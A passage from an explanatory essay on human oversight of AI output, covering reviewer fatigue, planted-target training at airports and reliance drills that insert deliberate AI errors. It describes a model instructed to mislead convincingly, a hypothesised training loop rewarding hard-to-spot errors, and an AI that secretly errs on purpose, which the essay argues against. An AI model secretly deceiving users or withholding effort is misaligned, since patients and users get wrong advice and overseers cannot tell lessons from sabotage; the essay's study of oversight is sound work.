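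The rise in interruptions could have happened without anyone becoming more watchful, because experienced users let more sessions run without approvals. If users at every level of experience interrupted 1% of turns when they approved each step and 21% when they didn't, and all sessions were equally long, then increasing the share of sessions without approvals from 20% to 40% would raise the average interruption rate from 5% to 9%, which matches the observed rise. Some interruptions also weren't responses to errors. Users interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%.

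### Whether agents wear down oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the more people supervise agents, the worse they become at it. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent produces plans, actions and results faster than its user can review them, while the user is also trying to get a job done.
2. Repeated requests for approval tire users, who stop paying close attention to what they approve.
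3. Users who hand over the work also get less practice at it, and so lose the skills they need to recognise an error.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, they reward output that is easy to approve, including errors that are hard to see.

The third step is an old idea. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the operator of a highly automated system gets too little practice to take over when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. The fourth step is newer and would make the problem grow by itself, because people's failure to notice errors would shape the errors that later models make.

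Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They argue that users of a search engine evaluate results, whereas users of an agent must authorise actions within a long plan already under way. They also cite reports of mental fatigue among users and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. They doubt that people can adapt fast enough when agents change so quickly.

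The evidence supports some steps of the argument better than others. The testers' falling rejection rate fits the claim about fatigue, but a decline within one session is weak evidence of what happens over months. Reports of fatigue come from people who chose to write about it, so they may not be representative, and brain activity during essay writing is very indirect evidence of the ability to find a bug. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and give no example of it. *EduPanel* does support their point about speed, because changing the model changed the pattern of errors that a user would have had to learn.

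There is also some evidence that users are adapting. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers had begun to develop their own ways of overseeing coding agents, from configuration and planning through to later checks. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, which would spare them many small requests. Neither source shows that users catch more errors as a result. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limiting approval to the actions that need human judgement, so the two sides partly agree about what good adaptation would look like.

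### What would decide between them

The two views predict different changes in the same users as they gain experience. If users adapt, the share of harmful actions they stop should hold steady or rise, even as they let more harmless ones through unread. If supervising agents wears them down, that share should fall. Approval rates can't show which view is right because both predict that experienced users will approve more automatically.

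Companies that run agents already have much of the data needed. Anthropic has used a model to grade flagged sessions for how much harm they contained and whether the user had asked for it. Grading a random sample of sessions in the same way, with people checking some of the grades, could show how many harmful actions users stopped and how many harmless ones they blocked. Researchers would need to follow the same people from their first sessions, since those who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start. They would also need to account for experienced users taking on harder tasks.

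How long any decline lasted would also help distinguish fatigue from lost skill. Fatigue should lift after a night's rest, but lost skill should still show when a rested person reviews code with plenty of time. Researchers could test developers at the start and end of a working day and again after several months. They could also randomly assign some developers to work without an agent one day a week. If those developers remained better at finding errors than the others, lack of practice would be a likely cause of the others' decline.

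The training loop needs a separate test. Developers could train two copies of a model, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from reviewers at the end of long sessions. New reviewers, who didn't know which copy they were checking, would look for errors in the work of both. If they found a smaller share of the errors made by the copy trained on approvals from tired reviewers, that would be evidence that the loop can occur in practice.

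## Whether errors should be planted on purpose

An organisation that wants its staff to see more errors has three options. It can leave a system's natural errors unfixed. It can plant errors, reveal each one soon afterwards and withdraw it before it does harm. Or it can use an AI system that errs on purpose and never tells anyone.

An error that users miss stays in the finished work if it is left unfixed or kept secret, but not if the organisation withdraws it. This changes the earlier calculation, in which doubling a machine's error rate from 2% to 4% meant that users had to catch 65% of errors instead of 30% to keep uncaught errors at 1.4% of output. If the organisation instead plants errors in another 2% of the output and withdraws them all, uncaught errors fall below 1.4% as soon as users catch more than 30% of the natural ones.

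Leaving errors unfixed can at least be honest, since the organisation can publish the machine's true error rate. It may even suit an employer, as in Athey, Bryan and Gans's model, where a less reliable AI makes staff work harder. But customers, patients or passengers suffer from the errors that staff miss.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports have used planted targets for more than twenty years. Screeners search X-ray images of luggage for guns, knives and bombs, which they hardly ever see. A system called threat image projection adds fictional ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe how it works with cabin bags:

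1. While a screener examines a real passenger's bag, the software adds a stored image of a threat at a random position.
2. The screener has a limited time to report it.
3. A message tells the screener whether they found or missed the fictional threat. A message also appears if they report a threat when the software has not added one.
4. The software records the response, and the airport calculates the share of fictional threats that each screener finds, called the hit rate.

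At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

The comparison with AI is useful because someone who reviews the work of a good AI system is also searching for something rare, the AI's mistakes. It is inexact because the X-ray machine only displays the bag and gives no advice, so a fictional gun is not an error by the machine.

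The scores are not always reliable enough to judge individuals. Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners' hit rates on odd and even days, which should agree closely if the score measures a stable skill. Among 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven months. Among 74 screeners of checked luggage, who saw harder images, it was 0.70 with one month and above 0.9 with six months or more. The cabin images may have been so easy that nearly everyone scored well, which left few differences to measure.

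A screener can also have a high hit rate because they raise the alarm often, since one who called every bag dangerous would never miss a threat. The rate at which cabin screeners raised alarms when no fictional threat was shown ranged from 0% to 19%. The system for checked luggage partly solves this problem by also showing fictional harmless bags, so that the airport can count false alarms.

### Why people miss rare targets

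Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in the 2005 study missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner or become less willing to report one.

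This happens to experts at work too. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where cancer was common. According to the trade report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the single session.

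These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiment in which people caught about the same share of an automated display's errors whether it was wrong 5% or 30% of the time. The tasks were very different, which may explain the conflict, but the rare-target effect may also appear mainly when errors are rarer than 5%. Many useful machines are wrong less than 5% of the time, so the effect is some of the better evidence that people miss a larger share of a machine's errors when it is more dependable.

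In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Pairing searchers and making people respond more slowly did not help. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that helped was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a test in which people searched X-ray images of luggage in 1,000 trials without feedback, and 2% of the trials contained a target. Among these trials, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 in which half the images contained a target and people learned whether they had been right. People then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones.

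They also raised more false alarms, and their skill at telling targets from harmless images (*d′*) stayed about the same. The bursts had made them more willing to report a target. That can be worthwhile at an airport, where a false alarm usually leads to a bag search and a miss could kill people. It would be less useful to someone reviewing AI output who already rejects too much correct work. Two later studies, of airport screeners and of specialists who look for cervical cancer in cell samples, found that bursts improved skill as well. But Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

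### Planted targets throughout the work

Chen and Howe tried to make the effect last by mixing planted targets in with the ordinary images throughout. They compared this with the practice of an Australian breast screening service, where two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. In Chen and Howe's version, one person read each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Chen and Howe told participants about the extra targets because they thought professional radiologists could not be deceived in a real clinic.

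Chen and Howe's participants were not radiologists and searched for letters or blurred discs. With planted targets, they found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in skill. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial. Their comparison was demanding, though, because the planted targets had to do better than a second reader. The two performed about equally well for about the same number of images, which is disappointing for a new screening method but doesn't show that planted targets are useless where there is only one reader.

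Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got better results with an easier task. Students looked for a T among Ls in 250 trials, a tenth of which contained a T. The researchers added either a burst of 50 trials or 50 trials with a T, scattered through the session, both with feedback. Both methods helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed at around 2% or below.

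When students had to look for both Ts and Os but the planted targets were all of one kind, they got better at finding that kind but not the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that planted targets draw people's eyes towards objects that resemble them. In the last experiment, where four-fifths of the planted targets were of one kind, students found 78.9% of the real targets of that kind, up from 70.5%. They found 69.9% of the other kind, up from 66.9%, a rise that could easily be due to chance. The effect of training with automation failures was similarly specific in the Berlin experiments.

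Feedback raised accuracy, but planted targets also helped students who received no feedback. The benefit for these students was limited to the kind of target they saw often. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making people expect more targets of that kind.

Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted threat image projection than at airports that had not. The two groups of airports may differ in other ways, and because performance data from the system are classified, outsiders cannot easily check how much of the difference in detection it caused.

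### Reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a similar test for people who take advice from AI. They define a user as over-reliant if the user tries to follow AI advice on a problem that the user would solve better alone. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes the advice worse and checks whether the user still tries to follow it. Hunter and colleagues compare drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test employees.

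Investigators first choose which mistakes to plant. A mistake should not be too obvious, but it must be serious enough that the user would have done better alone. A small mistake is enough if any error is unacceptable. But when speed also matters, a quick answer with a minor flaw may be better than a slow, perfect one, so managers have to decide how bad an answer must be before accepting it counts as over-reliance. If they can't decide, they can plant mistakes of varying severity and see which ones people miss.

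The AI can write the mistakes itself. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, an exam question about a breathless woman with an unusual heart sound. The model usually gave the right answer, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. When they instructed it to mislead the user convincingly, it answered that she had a narrowed heart valve and gave a plausible explanation.

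Next, investigators assess the risk. Unannounced drills during normal work show most accurately how people behave, but they are also the most dangerous. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where people are short of time, decisions are open-ended or irreversible, or there are few other safeguards. Managers can schedule drills to avoid emergencies, and some staff can have the right to suspend a drill. For nuclear command and control, the researchers would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

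Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients' emails. In about one draft in a thousand, the AI adds a small but important medical error. The email system blocks outgoing messages during the drill, so the error can't reach a patient. If the doctor tries to send the draft, the investigators immediately explain the mistake and flag the doctor as possibly over-reliant. They then check for harm and explain in a debriefing that AI makes mistakes but can also notice illnesses that doctors overlook. Doctors who keep failing might take a course, and if many fail, the hospital might change its procedures.

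All of this is a proposal, and Hunter and colleagues also outline a trial to test it. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, a second would have AI help, and a third would have the same help but with one or two planted mistakes, followed by feedback. If drills work, the third group should follow fewer of the AI's other mistakes than the second without doing worse overall. The trial would show whether one or two drills help for the rest of the hour, but not whether they help for months.

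Researchers have often shown people wrong AI output for other purposes. The experiments that Blanchard and colleagues list include wrong advice about mazes and law school entrance test questions. The dangerous command that Anthropic put in its testers' approval requests was in effect a single drill. These experiments show that planted errors can reveal how people rely on AI, but not that repeated drills help people rely on it better.

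### What a failed drill means

One planted error per thousand emails may be too few to keep anyone alert. At that rate, a doctor who handles 50 AI drafts on each of 240 working days would see 12 a year. Becker and colleagues planted a target in one trial in six, and the cabin-baggage system that Hofer and Schwaninger studied projected a threat about once in 50 bags.

Twelve drills are also too few to judge a doctor. A doctor who would catch 80% of planted errors in the long run could easily score anywhere from about 60% to 100% in a given year. A hospital with 100 such doctors would have 1,200 results, enough to estimate the average to within about 2 percentage points. At this rate, a hospital could learn from drills whether its doctors as a group check their drafts, but not which doctors need training.

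Missing a planted error also doesn't prove that someone relies on AI too much, since not checking a very reliable AI can be the right decision. Hunter and colleagues' definition applies to one problem at a time, but the value of a checking habit depends on all of the AI's outputs.

Drills can, however, make it practical to pay people for finding errors. In the earlier example, the bonus for each error found had to be at least 250 when one output in a hundred was wrong. If the AI makes only one error in 100,000 outputs, the bonus must be at least 250,000. An organisation that plants errors in one output in a hundred can motivate the same checking with a bonus of 250, and it also knows how many planted errors each person missed. It should still consider whether that much checking is worthwhile, because only the natural errors do harm.

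### Objections to planted errors

A planted error that users miss does as much harm as a natural one. Blocking outgoing emails keeps the error from being sent that way, but a doctor might still remember the false information or repeat it to a colleague. The table uses the earlier example of a machine that is wrong 2% of the time and adds planted errors to another 2% of its output. It shows the share of errors that users must catch to keep harmful errors at 1.4% of output, if they catch planted and natural errors equally often.

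| Share of missed planted errors that escape | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 53% |
| All | 65% |

Planting errors can therefore be worthwhile even if people occasionally miss a planted error, as long as the practice makes them noticeably better at catching errors. An average benefit is little reassurance when a single missed error could be catastrophic, so Hunter and colleagues keep the most dangerous work out of live drills.

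People may also learn to recognise the tests instead of the faults. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images that contained fictional threats. After adjusting for the number of missed threats in the sample, they found that 34% of such images either had a visible flaw in how the software had placed the threat or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added the threat to a bag. They think the system still serves its purpose because most images look realistic, but they warn that screeners might search for flaws in the images rather than for threats.

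Planted AI errors could have the same weakness. A model instructed to mislead may make different mistakes from those it makes in normal use, so users could pass every drill without getting better at finding natural errors. Organisations could reduce this problem by reusing mistakes the AI has actually made. They would still have to cover many kinds of mistake, because Becker and colleagues found no benefit for targets they never planted. They also could not plant kinds that nobody has discovered yet.

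Users who discover that an organisation has been tricking them may also lose trust in the AI, their employer or both. Hunter and colleagues worry that drills could make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice or drive them to unmonitored AI tools. The evidence on these risks is indirect. People in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies often abandoned a model after seeing it err, but they had no reason to think anyone had planted the errors. A user who learns that an error was artificial has good reason not to count it against the AI.

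Keeping the whole programme secret also seems unnecessary. Airport screeners learn immediately when a threat was fictional. Chen and Howe's participants knew about the planted targets from the start and still found more of the real ones. An organisation can tell its staff that drills happen and keep only the timing secret. Staff would then have less to discover, though they might still resent the testing.

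The amount of extra work depends mostly on how often the organisation plants errors. Chen and Howe put the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 115 per 100,000. To raise the share of images with a tumour to 2%, a screening service would have to add about 1,900 planted images to every 100,000 real ones. To raise it to 10%, it would need about 11,000. People may also take longer to check the other images. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, participants took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when there were planted targets among the images, and 13.5 seconds when there were no planted targets. Planting only a few errors adds little work, but it probably also has little effect on attention.

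### An AI that errs in secret

An AI system that errs on purpose and never says so does all the harm of unfixed errors, because nobody corrects the ones that users miss. If users caught 44% of errors, like the experts in *EduPanel*, more than half would remain in the finished work. Users also couldn't learn from the errors they missed, because they would get no feedback on them.

If an organisation reveals a planted error afterwards, the error is still just as hard to recognise beforehand, so keeping it secret for good adds only the harm. This answers the possible objection that users can't recognise secret errors as tests, and so stay unsure in a way that drills can't achieve.

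Planting errors is also dishonest. The AI presents an answer it knows is wrong as its best, and deceives every user who doesn't notice. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic wrote that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it interacts with. The company also called it dishonest to give someone a watered-down result while pretending otherwise, and asked Claude not to secretly withhold effort on its tasks.

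OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and another is honesty and transparency. An AI that decided on its own to mislead users to make them more careful would go against both. The two companies have differed more over deception that someone has requested. In the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI let explicit instructions override the rule against lying, whereas Anthropic's constitution bars businesses that deploy Claude from having it deceive users against their interests.

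Advance consent makes a large difference to drills. A doctor who has agreed to receive occasional false drafts, and who learns about each one before it can do harm, is taking part in an exercise. Similarly, the honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution cover sincere assertions but not, for example, role-play that the user has set up. Consent has to be real, which is doubtful if staff would lose their jobs for refusing. An organisation could also have a person or separate software alter the AI's drafts, to avoid asking the AI to mislead anyone.

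Consent does much less to justify planted errors that stay secret. The doctor may have agreed to them, but the patient who receives wrong advice has not. Even a user who bears all the consequences has only agreed to use a less reliable machine, and a worse machine would give the same result without any deception.

Vodrahalli and colleagues partly defend misleading output. They argue that an AI should aim for the best decision by the person and the AI together, and that a less accurate confidence figure can serve that aim. But their method changed the AI's stated confidence, not its answers. Exaggerating that confidence helped because people followed good advice more often, whereas secret errors would give them bad advice to follow.

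Secret errors would also make an AI harder to supervise. An organisation that plants errors can keep a list of them and check any mistake against the list. If the AI chooses its own errors and tells nobody, its developers can't know whether a mistake is a lesson for the user, an ordinary fault or sabotage.
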